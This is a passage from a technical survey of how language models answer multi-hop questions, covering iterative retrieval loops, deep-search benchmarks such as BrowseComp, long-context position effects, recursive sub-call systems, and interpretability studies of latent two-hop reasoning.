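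When the system fetched 20 passages per sub-question and a reranker kept the best three, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.9%. The gain was 25.3 points on hops with retrieval failures, where the passage had been missing, but there was almost no gain on extraction failures. A standard reranker had done badly in Bacellar's single-pass test, where it compared each passage with the whole question. In a loop, it compares passages with a sub-question that often names the bridge entity, which probably explains much of the difference.

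Adding passages helped less than choosing them better. In another experiment, the system rephrased each sub-question and added three more passages, which raised accuracy from 51.9% to 54.6% but lowered it by 2.1 points on three-hop questions. When the system added passages only at hops where a small classifier predicted that the fact was missing, accuracy on three-hop questions rose by 2.1 points instead.

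Even when the classifier predicted that the facts for every hop were available, the model answered 31% of questions incorrectly. The classifier makes mistakes, but some of these wrong answers probably came from a failure to join the facts rather than to retrieve them.

### Questions that give the chain away

The Halden question contains its own search plan. It mentions an architect, a birthplace and a mayor in a fixed order, so the agent only has to fill in the names. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) calls this path hinting and contrasts it with two other ways of asking for the same person:

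- **Path hint:** "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" Each phrase specifies a lookup.
- **Specification hint:** The question asks for a former footballer who presents on a particular radio station and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a political candidate in 2007. The agent can look for people who fit and check the details.
- **No hint:** "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The agent has to discover the path through Kane's brother Chad, Chad's stepmother Nicole and her husband Graham.

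In the code example from the first section, the request to predict the total contains almost no hints, because it doesn't mention the imports that lead to `rates.json`.

The researchers built 200 hint-free questions from simple questions whose answer was one link away in Wikipedia. They removed that link and found the shortest remaining path. They masked each name on the path so that an agent could find it only by visiting the page before it. They kept a question only if a large Qwen3 model failed without documents, succeeded with all the evidence, and failed when any piece was missing.

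Of 25 models from 2025, OpenAI's o3-Pro did best, with 56.0% correct, while GPT-5 and Grok-4 each scored 50.5%. Newer models have since overtaken all three, and these scores don't isolate the effect of hints. The masking makes the search artificially difficult, and the models had only 32,000 tokens of context. The example also assumes that the brothers Chad and Kane have the same father. Even so, the questions test whether an agent can work out what to look up, which HotpotQA and MuSiQue mostly don't test.

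### How a loop goes wrong

A wrong bridge entity sends every later search in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent confuses Halden Bridge with Corran Bridge, whose architect was born in Kell. Its next query is "Who is mayor of Kell?", and the search appears to have worked because it returns a clear answer from a document that matches the query perfectly. A better retriever wouldn't fix the error, because the query names the wrong town. To catch it, the agent has to check the earlier fact against its source.

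*Demystifying Deep Search* tested a system called EvidenceLoop, which breaks a proposed answer into separate claims, links each one to a stored passage and has another model check them. With DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model, accuracy rose from 20% to 25%, or ten more correct answers out of 200. The system also ran three searches in parallel and repeated the process up to three times, so checking may not account for the whole gain.

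An agent can also stop too early, as in the MuSiQue runs by Wei and colleagues. GPT-5 lacked at least part of the required knowledge for 21% of the hint-free questions, counting both the pages it visited and the facts it could remember. Its score for declining to answer in such cases was only 8.9 out of 100. The training reward can make early stopping worse. In preliminary runs, Tsymboi and colleagues found that rewarding precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant, led the model to finish with incomplete evidence, so they rewarded recall instead. Their software also prevents the model from finishing before the last round if at least half of the question's parts are unresolved.

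The third problem is that a long search fills the context with irrelevant pages, failed attempts and repeated results. GPT-5 had all the knowledge it needed for 158 of the 200 hint-free questions. It still failed on 52 of them because of this clutter, according to a test that compared its answers with and without it. On another 28, it failed to use a fact it could state when asked directly. The position of a fact in a long context also matters, which the next section covers.

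T-Search limits the buildup by working in up to five rounds of about 32,000 tokens each. At the end of a round, the model selects passages to keep, summarizes its progress and sets a goal for the next round. The software then discards the rest of the transcript. This keeps the context short, but the model loses any clue that looked unimportant and that it didn't save, unless another search finds it.

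### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests long searches on the open web. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The questions typically describe the target through several details without naming it, so they contain specification hints but usually don't give the path to the answer.

Scores are now around 90%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, reports 88.0% for a single Mythos 5 agent and 93.3% for a lead agent that could delegate work to others. R&D World (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 84.4%. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 92.1%, the highest of the 41 scores tracked by LLM Reference. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, so the benchmark no longer separates the strongest models well.

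These scores show that current agents can find very obscure facts, but BrowseComp grades only the final answer, so it doesn't show whether an agent found every link in the chain or guessed a candidate and confirmed a few details. Every question has an answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent recognizes when evidence is missing. The web also changes between runs, and pages that discuss the benchmark can reveal answers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists the sites blocked for BrowseComp. Anthropic uses a similar list for another benchmark to keep models from finding its answers online.

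BrowseComp-Plus removes some of this uncertainty by using a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 questions. It marks the documents that contain evidence, so researchers can measure the search separately from the answer. When Chen and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch with ITER, the searches returned 66.1% of the evidence documents, but the agent opened only 35.0%. It could read short excerpts of the others in the search results, which may sometimes have been enough. It answered 49.2% of the questions correctly.

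Higher recall did not always produce more correct answers. With AgentIR, another retriever for search agents, the same agent found 72.4% of the evidence and answered 50.4% of the questions correctly. With a larger version of ITER, it found 65.1% of the evidence and answered 51.2% correctly. These results are not comparable with the scores near 90% on BrowseComp, which come from much stronger models with far larger search budgets.

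### Searches and tokens

Long chains use many searches. With ITER, Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 18 tool calls per question on InfoSeek-Eval and 40 on BrowseComp-Plus. Each call was a search or a request to open a document. The limit was 50 calls, so many of the harder runs must have ended close to it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's BrowseComp score came from runs of up to 500 steps.

A single Mythos 5 agent could use up to 10 million tokens per BrowseComp question, and its software compressed the context whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. The 10-million-token limit is about 930 times IRCoT's average per question in the comparison by Rajesh and colleagues, though a typical question may need far less.

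Training a smaller model specifically for search can reduce search time. T-Search had about the same average recall after one round as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger general model, had after five, and it took 40% as long.

Several agents working together can also save time, but they use more tokens. In Anthropic's tests, a team of ten Mythos 5 agents finished BrowseComp questions 2.7 times as fast as a single agent and scored 4.2 points higher. The benefit came mainly from hard questions, where total time fell by a factor of 4.4. On a typical easier question, the team was slower than one agent because coordination took more time than searching in parallel saved.

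## Finding and joining evidence in a long context

An alternative to search is to put every document in the context window and let the model find what it needs. This rules out retrieval failures if the whole collection fits, but it can be expensive. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a standard price of $10 per million input tokens, so a question that fills a million-token window costs about $10. Even with every gold passage in its context, a model can still fail to use one of them.

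### How attention selects among passages

In each layer of a language model, a mechanism called attention controls how much each token draws on the others. The layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of each available token, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values $v_i$ in those proportions:

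$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. The weights always add up to 1, so tokens compete for them. Suppose the exponent for one relevant token is 5 higher than for all the others. That token gets about 60% of the weight among 100 others, but only 1.5% among 10,000. Real models make many such comparisons in parallel and can learn larger gaps, but the example shows why the same fact can be harder to pick out of a longer text.

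In a multi-hop question, the relevant passage may not stand out at first. Document C looks like any other town page until the model has identified "Elmsted", either in an earlier layer or in its written reasoning. So the missing bridge entity is a problem for attention as well as for search.

The order of the documents also matters, because in most language models each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Such a model can use Document A while processing Document C only if Document A comes first.

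### Longer inputs

*Context Rot* (2025), from the retrieval company Chroma, measured how input length affects 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma asked each model a question whose answer was in one sentence of a long text. The question and that sentence stayed the same while the amount of irrelevant text grew.

Accuracy fell as the input got longer, and it fell faster when the sentence had less in common with the question, as is usually the case in the later hops of a chain. A single distractor also lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. For example, when the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor.

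Chroma also tried 11 positions for the sentence and found no notable difference between them. Position had a much larger effect in a study that tested smaller models on two-hop questions.

### Position and distance

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave models 18 documents, two of them gold. They divided the 18 positions into beginning, middle and end groups of six. One test put both gold documents in the same group, one to five places apart, and the other put them in different groups. The main test used 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one. The five main models, from 2024 and 2025, had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model was tested on 600 of the questions.

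Ministral-8B answered 29.71% of the questions correctly with both gold documents at the beginning, 18.67% with both in the middle, and 21.54% with one in each group. Across models, moving both documents to another group changed accuracy by 8.31 points on average, while changing the distance between them within a group changed it by 1.87.

Zhang, Meng and Collier call this the "Weakest Link Effect", meaning that accuracy depends on the group containing the worst-placed fact. Earlier work, including that of Baker and co-authors in 2024, found instead that accuracy falls steadily as the facts move apart. Distance and position are easy to confuse. Among 18 documents, for instance, two facts 12 places apart must be in the first and last groups. Testing several distances within each group separates the two effects.

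The "weakest link" description is too strong, however. Ministral's score of 21.54% is about halfway between its score for the weaker group and the average of the two groups, 24.19%. A simpler explanation comes close. If the model finds each fact independently, with a probability that depends on its group, the expected score is the geometric mean of the two results:

$$\sqrt{29.71 \times 18.67} \approx 23.6.$$

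The observed score is only two points lower.

The same paper's results on 2WikiMultihopQA also cast doubt on the importance of the groups. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B on questions that chain two facts:

| Positions of the gold documents | Groups | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | both beginning | 35.2% |
| 1 and 6 | both beginning | 33.8% |
| 1 and 7 | beginning and middle | 33.7% |
| 1 and 13 | beginning and end | 32.5% |
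| 6 and 12 | beginning and middle | 24.6% |
| 7 and 8 | both middle | 24.9% |

Moving the second fact from position 6 to position 7 puts it in a different group but barely changes accuracy. Moving the facts from positions 1 and 7 to positions 6 and 12 keeps each fact in its group and the distance between them the same, yet accuracy falls by nine points. Across all five models, the first change lowers accuracy by at most 1.1 points, and the second lowers it by between 5.7 and 9.9.

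On these questions, the main advantage came from having a fact in the first document. The same-group test always put one gold document at the start of its group, so every run with both facts at the beginning had this advantage. On MuSiQue, the researchers report that accuracy was flat across positions within each pair of groups, so the first document may matter less there. Results on both datasets suggest that position matters more than distance, but the evidence for sharp boundaries between groups is weak.

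### Overlooked evidence and failure to combine it

A wrong answer could mean that the model overlooked a document or that it combined both documents incorrectly. To separate these cases, Zhang, Meng and Collier added the instruction "The answer is in Document X and Document Y" to the prompt. When the instruction named the gold documents, accuracy on MuSiQue rose by 4.83 to 11.49 points for facts in the end group, depending on the model, and by as much as 12.12 points for facts in the middle.

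The researchers treat this gain as an upper bound on the errors caused by overlooked evidence. The instruction directs the model's attention to the right documents, but it also reduces the candidates from 18 to two, which makes the facts easier to combine. Some of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with overlooked documents.

It is an upper bound only if the instruction works perfectly, which it probably does not. With both facts in the middle, the instruction raised Ministral-8B's score from 18.67% to 26.50%. When the model received only the two gold documents, it scored 37.40%. The other 16 documents therefore still lowered the score after the instruction, and some of that loss may have come from overlooked evidence.

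Even with no distractors, Ministral-8B got 62.6% of the questions wrong. Exact match rejects some correct answers, such as those written as full sentences, and the researchers estimate that a more lenient measure would add 8 to 15 points to the score. About half the answers would still be wrong, even though the evidence was hard to miss. The paper's suggestion that the compositionality gap is often a failure of attention goes beyond this evidence, because the study did not test the single hops separately.

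An instruction that names the wrong documents can make a model less accurate than it would be with no instruction. When both facts were at the beginning, such an instruction cut the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 38.22% to 19.00%. Naming one right document and one wrong one still helped when the facts were split between the beginning and the middle, raising accuracy from 30.50% to 35.83%.

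Qwen3-8B offers the most informative comparison because it can either answer immediately or write out its thinking first. According to the paper, the thinking version does as well with all 18 documents as with only the two gold ones. If distractors don't lower a model's score, few of its errors probably come from overlooking documents, and the rest must come from misreading the evidence, combining it incorrectly, or faults in the questions. Both versions have the same parameters, so the improvement with thinking would also show that written reasoning can overcome poor placement of the evidence.

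This result holds mainly for NeoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about invented news events. Position affected all models less there, perhaps because the answer options gave them something to look for. On MuSiQue, distractors did lower the thinking version's score, according to the paper's appendix. Naming the gold documents also raised that score by 2.57 to 5.26 points when both were in the same group, so the model was still overlooking some evidence. Thinking used about 1,485 output tokens per NeoQA question, compared with 243 without it.

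### References to later code

In code, the order of the evidence can matter as much as its position. Assogba and Ren (2024), in *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, tested whether models could follow function calls through prompts of up to 8,000 tokens. A simplified version of their two-step task looks like this:

```
def key():
    return value()

# ... unrelated functions ...

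def value():
    return "xdfgew"

# ... unrelated functions ...

assert key() == "
```

The model has to complete the last line with the string that `key` returns. A three-step version adds another function between the two. In a fourth task, `key` joins the strings from two functions. The real prompts used random names and strings, so the model could not rely on memory.

Here `key` calls a function that the prompt defines later, which Assogba and Ren call a forward reference. For many of the eight models, forward references made performance up to twice as bad. The largest drops were 44.9% for StarCoderBase-7B, 19.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 12.3% for GPT-4o. All these models date from 2023 or 2024.

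The likely reason is that a model can attend only to earlier text. If `value` comes first, the model can find the string while it processes `key`, and the last line then needs only one lookup. With a forward reference, the string isn't available yet when the model reaches `key`, so the model has to do more of the work at the last line. The models had to complete that line without writing out any reasoning first. The checkout program has the same problem if the prompt lists `checkout.py` first and `rates.json` last. Reversing the order of the files would put each definition before the code that uses it.

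The effect of distance varied by model. On the two-step task, the GPT-4o models did about equally well however far apart the functions were. StarCoderBase models got worse as distance increased, but only with forward references. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, StarCoder2-7B and Mistral-7B did worst at moderate distances and well at the largest ones, which put the two functions near the beginning and end of the prompt. This again suggests that position can matter more than distance.

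Some models also have a hard limit on how far back each layer can attend. Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B use a sliding window that covers only the most recent 4,096 tokens. Information can in theory travel further by passing from layer to layer, but both models failed even the one-step task when the function was more than about 4,000 tokens from the end.

The wrong answers suggest that models both overlooked evidence and failed to combine it. About 20% of these answers were strings from distractor functions. When the task was to join two strings, about a third of the wrong answers contained only one. Adding comments that listed which functions call which others improved performance up to threefold. These comments came from ordinary programming tools, so the model no longer had to find the links itself.

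### GraphWalks

GraphWalks tests chains at much greater lengths. OpenAI introduced it in 2025 with GPT-4.1. The prompt contains a long list of links between nodes, and the model has to follow them. Here is a small example:

```
a1 -> b2
a1 -> c3
b2 -> d4
c3 -> d4
c3 -> e5
d4 -> f6
```

One type of question requires a breadth-first search, which first finds every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on. From `a1`, the first step reaches `b2` and `c3`, and the second reaches `d4` and `e5`, which are the correct answer for a depth of two. The other type requires finding a node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it. The parents of `d4` are `b2` and `c3`. The score is F1, which penalizes both missing and extra nodes. A model that answered only `d4` to the first question would score 67%.

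Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives these F1 scores for contexts of 256,000 and one million tokens:

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, 256K | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first search, 1M | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |
| Parents, 256K | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1M | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |

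The GPT-5.5 scores come from OpenAI and may not be fully comparable. For its own models, Anthropic changed the scoring to give credit for a correct empty answer and reworded the search prompt to ask for nodes at an exact depth.

Finding parents takes one lookup across the whole list, while each lookup in a breadth-first search depends on earlier ones. At the longer length, Mythos 5 lost only 2.5 points on parents but 11.7 on searches, so most of its difficulty came from following chains. GPT-5.5 lost 31.6 points on parents, so it often missed links even when there was no chain to follow. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks prompt also contains a larger graph, which makes the task harder, so length alone does not explain these declines.

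GraphWalks also differs from real documents because every link has the same format and a node's name is identical wherever it appears. In real documents, Clara Voss may be called "the architect" or "she", another person may have the same name, or a fact may be missing. The reader also has to decide which relationship to follow, such as her birthplace rather than her later home. On the other hand, a model can't rely on memory or plausible guesses in GraphWalks, and every line looks like possible evidence. GraphWalks is a good test of following known links, but it doesn't test whether a model can recognize a link in ordinary text.

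The long-context sections of Anthropic's later cards for Claude Opus 5 (July) and Fable 5.1 (September) omit GraphWalks and report only ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5. Anthropic considers ProgramBench closer to practical use, but its score reflects programming skill as well as long-context reading.

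OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's results on a different test, MRCR, in which the model must find a specific request among several similar ones in a long conversation. Astra scored 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in finding evidence among similar distractors, but the task does not require the model to connect a chain of facts.

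### Splitting the context among sub-calls

A short program could solve GraphWalks perfectly by storing the links and looking them up. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, apply a similar idea to ordinary text. Their system keeps the prompt outside the model's context window, as a variable in a Python session:

1. The model receives the length of the prompt, a short excerpt from its start and instructions for accessing the rest.
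2. It writes code to search the prompt or divide it into parts.
3. The code can call a language model on any part and store the answer in another variable. These are called sub-calls.
4. The model sees a shortened version of anything the code prints, then writes more code.
5. The loop ends when the code sets a variable that holds the final answer.

For the Halden question, the code might look like this:

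```
def find(question):
    for part in parts:
        answer = ask_model(question, part)
        if answer:
            return answer

architect = find("Who was the architect of Halden Bridge?")
town = find(f"Where was {architect} born?")
mayor = find(f"Who is mayor of {town}?")
```

Each sub-call reads a short text, so fewer distractors compete for attention. The hops still have to run in order, and the variables store the bridge entities from each hop for use in the next.

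The researchers tested the system with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. One test used 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, each with 1,000 documents that included the evidence. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about code repositories. OOLONG requires the model to classify and count nearly every line of its input, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of lines.

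| | BrowseComp-Plus | CodeQA | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 6M–11M | 23K–4.2M | 131K | 32K |
| GPT-5 reads the input directly | 0.0 | 24.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent summarizes as the context fills | 70.5 | 58.0 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt in a variable, no sub-calls | 88.0 | 58.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Prompt in a variable, with sub-calls | 91.3 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
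| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit in its 272,000-token window. Most of the improvement there came from keeping the text outside the window and searching it with code. Sub-calls added only five correct answers out of 150, and OpenCode did slightly better without this system. Sub-calls made a larger difference on the two OOLONG tests, where almost every line affects the answer and a keyword search cannot narrow down the text.

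The system answered BrowseComp-Plus questions for an average of $0.99 each. The researchers estimate that GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 just to read all the documents, if they fit in its context window. The system's costs varied widely between questions because some runs went on for a long time without finding an answer.

Allowing sub-calls to make their own sub-calls raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58.0 to 76.0 with three levels. But Qwen3-Coder's score on CodeQA fell from 66.0 without sub-calls to 56.0 with one level and 44.0 with three. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute the poor results with more levels to errors in Qwen3-Coder's code, which also affected the sub-calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports unnecessary sub-calls, badly formatted output and long delays.

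A sub-call can also hide a mistake. In the related design in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the main model receives only the sub-call's answer. This keeps its context short, but the main model can't check the answer against the text unless it also requests the evidence.

Dividing a problem correctly is a separate difficulty. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also tested their system on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% on its own and 50.6% with the system, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the prompt included hints about how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%.

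## Joining two facts in a single forward pass

A model can answer a multi-hop question incorrectly even when it needs no documents because it learned all the facts in training. For example, it may name John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as Lennon's spouse, yet give a wrong answer when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Press and co-authors introduced the compositionality gap in 2022 to measure this failure.

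### Measuring the gap

As a formula, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with both hops right but the two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{questions with both hops right}}$$

For example, suppose a model gets 1,000 two-hop questions and answers both single hops correctly for 400 of them. If it answers 240 of those 400 two-hop questions correctly, the gap is 160/400, or 40%. The other 600 questions don't count, because a wrong answer there could mean the model lacks one of the facts.

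Press and co-authors tested the GPT-3 models, with up to 175 billion parameters, and found that the gap did not shrink as the models grew. Later models show some improvement with size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on four tasks, including naming the capital of the country that contains a given park. The gap fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion, but the 405-billion model did no better than the 70-billion one.

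A gap can come from unreliable recall rather than a failure to join the facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model can answer a sub-question correctly once without being able to do so reliably. A model that retrieves each fact on 90% of attempts and joins facts perfectly will still fail 19% of two-hop questions after passing both single-hop checks, because $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. Memorized answers, by contrast, make the gap look too small.

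### When the bridge entity appears too late

Each layer of a language model updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's representation. To answer a two-hop question in one forward pass, the model has to retrieve two facts from its parameters as these representations move through the layers. For the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the process should go like this:

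1. In the early layers, the representation of "Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon, the bridge entity.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "is".
3. In the later layers, the model retrieves Lennon's spouse, and the last token comes to encode Yoko Ono.

The layers run once, in a fixed order, and each has its own parameters. Suppose a 32-layer model stores the fact about Lennon's spouse in layers 8 to 12. It can complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", because the name is present from the first layer. But if the model does not work out "Lennon" from the two-hop query until layer 15, the layers that store the second fact have already run.

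Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six models. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata and removed any that a model could answer from a shortened prompt such as "The spouse of Imagine is". To find out what a representation encoded, they copied it into another prompt that led the model to describe it. The representation at the end of the first hop (at "Imagine" in the example) revealed the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer usually became readable several layers later, at the last token of the query.

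They then tried to repair failed queries with a method called back-patching. They recorded a token's representation at a later layer, ran the same query again with that representation inserted at an earlier layer, and let the rest of the forward pass continue as usual. This let the model use its early layers a second time, with no new training or parameters.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge first readable, correct answers | Bridge first readable, failed answers | Failures repaired by back-patching the last token |
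|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 9.1 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | layer 7.7 | layer 7.4 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 11.9 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | layer 27.1 | layer 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | layer 5.4 | layer 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | layer 5.0 | layer 6.3 | 62% |

The layer figures are averages over the cases where the bridge was readable. Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of failures when applied at the end of the first hop instead.

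These repairs show that the model could produce many of the answers it had missed, but the percentages overstate how well back-patching would work in practice. A query counted as repaired if any pair of a later and an earlier layer produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the successes may have been luck. Nobody could choose the right pair without already having the answer, and Biran and colleagues do not propose back-patching as a practical method.

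The evidence that a late bridge causes the failures is also mixed. The bridge appeared more than one layer later in failed queries for only three of the six models. In Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failed queries, yet this model had the highest repair rate, 66%. The correct answer was readable at the last token in 33% to 65% of failed queries. In those cases the model seems to have retrieved the second fact and then produced a different answer, which a late bridge doesn't explain.

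### Evidence against a fixed order of hops

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used the same reading method on questions of up to four hops that the models had answered correctly. If the model resolves the hops in order, the final answer should become readable after the bridge entities. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Hops in the question | First bridge entity readable at the named subject | Final answer readable at the last token |
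|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 |
| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 |
| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 |

For four-hop questions, the answer appeared before even the first bridge entity did. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many facts suggested by the question's wording, including facts from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer. For example, a question about the capital of some country could activate several capitals before the model has identified the country.

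Liu and colleagues found the usual order on two-hop queries, which is consistent with the findings of Biran and colleagues, but their results show that the same account can't simply be extended to longer chains. The early answers may also come partly from memorized associations, since the questions were selected for correct answers and not screened for shortcuts.

An answer can be readable in a representation without influencing the output. Liu and colleagues tested for this influence by replacing parts of the representations with versions from a run with the subject's name corrupted. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, early-layer changes near the end of the question affected the answer more than changes at the subject, but in Llama 3 8B they had much less effect than changes at the subject. The early answer therefore seems to matter less in the stronger model.

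Language models do not always answer two-hop questions by first retrieving the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that when Llama 3 3B had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym was readable before the Spanish one. When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director before the year appeared. The model may have learned a direct association between film and year, or it may encode the director in a form that their methods could not detect. Whether the intermediate answer was readable was only weakly related to accuracy.

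### Queries without shortcuts

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) tried to exclude memorized associations. One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without retrieving her birth year, because many texts mention both her and the country.

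The researchers started with about 100,000 test cases from Wikidata. They kept only those whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from public training data. This left 7,232 queries, which they called SOCRATES. For each model, they also excluded queries that it could answer with the subject removed, and responses in which it wrote out the bridge entity. They then measured how often the model answered the two-hop query correctly when it had both single hops right, which equals one minus the compositionality gap.

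For 85% of the questions used by Press and co-authors, the same check found the subject and the answer together in at least one document of a public training collection. This does not prove that models had memorized the answers, but the gap they reported may have been too small.

Of the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best, with 8.4% and 7.6% correct when they had to answer immediately. With a written chain of thought, GPT-4o reached 92.8%. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also reason in writing before they answer, but they still had gaps of 18% and 31% on the tasks of Khandelwal and Pavlick.

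The low scores for immediate answers depend heavily on the type of bridge entity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% when the bridge was a country and 6.7% when it was a year, while GPT-4o scored 84.5% and 5.7%. Year questions make up 6,975 of the 7,232 queries (96%), so the overall score mainly measures how well models connect facts through a year. Most of these questions ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born. Only 166 queries have a country as the bridge, because people and facts about their countries often appear in the same document.

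Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because facts about countries more often appear together, or already combined, in training texts. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the next section covers newer ones.

### Facts invented for the test

Filtering can never fully rule out that a model saw the answer in training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by teaching models invented facts. A typical pair was "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and the two-hop question asked where Russ's spouse was born.

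They created 693 such pairs and fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 phrasings of each question and answer. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both immediately and with the steps written out, which gave the models examples of the skill. The other 243 pairs appeared only as single facts, and their two-hop questions were used as the test.

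The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The researchers also checked the answer probabilities for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and found that both models gave the correct city about the same probability as an answer taken from a different question.

The same kind of model did better in three other settings:

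- **Both facts in one training document:** Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions immediately. It may have learned to connect Russ directly with Showing, since the two names appeared together.
- **Both facts in the prompt:** The model also had some success when the prompt contained the two facts among ten unrelated pairs. Here it could use attention to find them and did not have to retrieve them from its parameters.
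- **An invented fact followed by a real one:** The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

The result with real facts is the clearest evidence that a model can join separately learned facts in one forward pass, because no training text could have linked the fictional person to the answer. When asked for the second fact alone, the model was correct only about 65% of the time. If all its correct two-hop answers came from those cases, it succeeded on about 31% of the questions for which it had both facts, a gap of about 69%.

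Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is a mismatch between outputs and inputs. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. The internal representation that produces "Hay" may not work as the input for retrieving Hay's birthplace. A written chain of thought avoids the mismatch because the name enters the next forward pass as an ordinary input.

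The researchers also tested whether the order in which the layers stored the facts caused the failure. They taught Llama 3 8B the first facts using only its earlier layers and the second facts using only later ones, then trained all layers on two-hop questions. Accuracy on new two-hop questions stayed near zero. Even if the model stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs should be in a usable order, so storage order alone would not reduce accuracy to chance. However, the staged training also damaged the model's recall of single facts, so it may have disrupted more than the storage order.

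In another attempt, the researchers rewarded the model during training for encoding the bridge entity in its tenth layer. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

### What training teaches each layer

Small models trained from scratch give a clearer view of how this skill develops, because researchers control all the training data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer model on a network of 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. The training data included all 40,000 single facts, along with many two-hop combinations built from only 95% of them. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

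After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned nearly all its training data, but it had never answered more than 9.2% of new combinations correctly. Its accuracy on these combinations kept rising with further training and became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. For combinations of reserved facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

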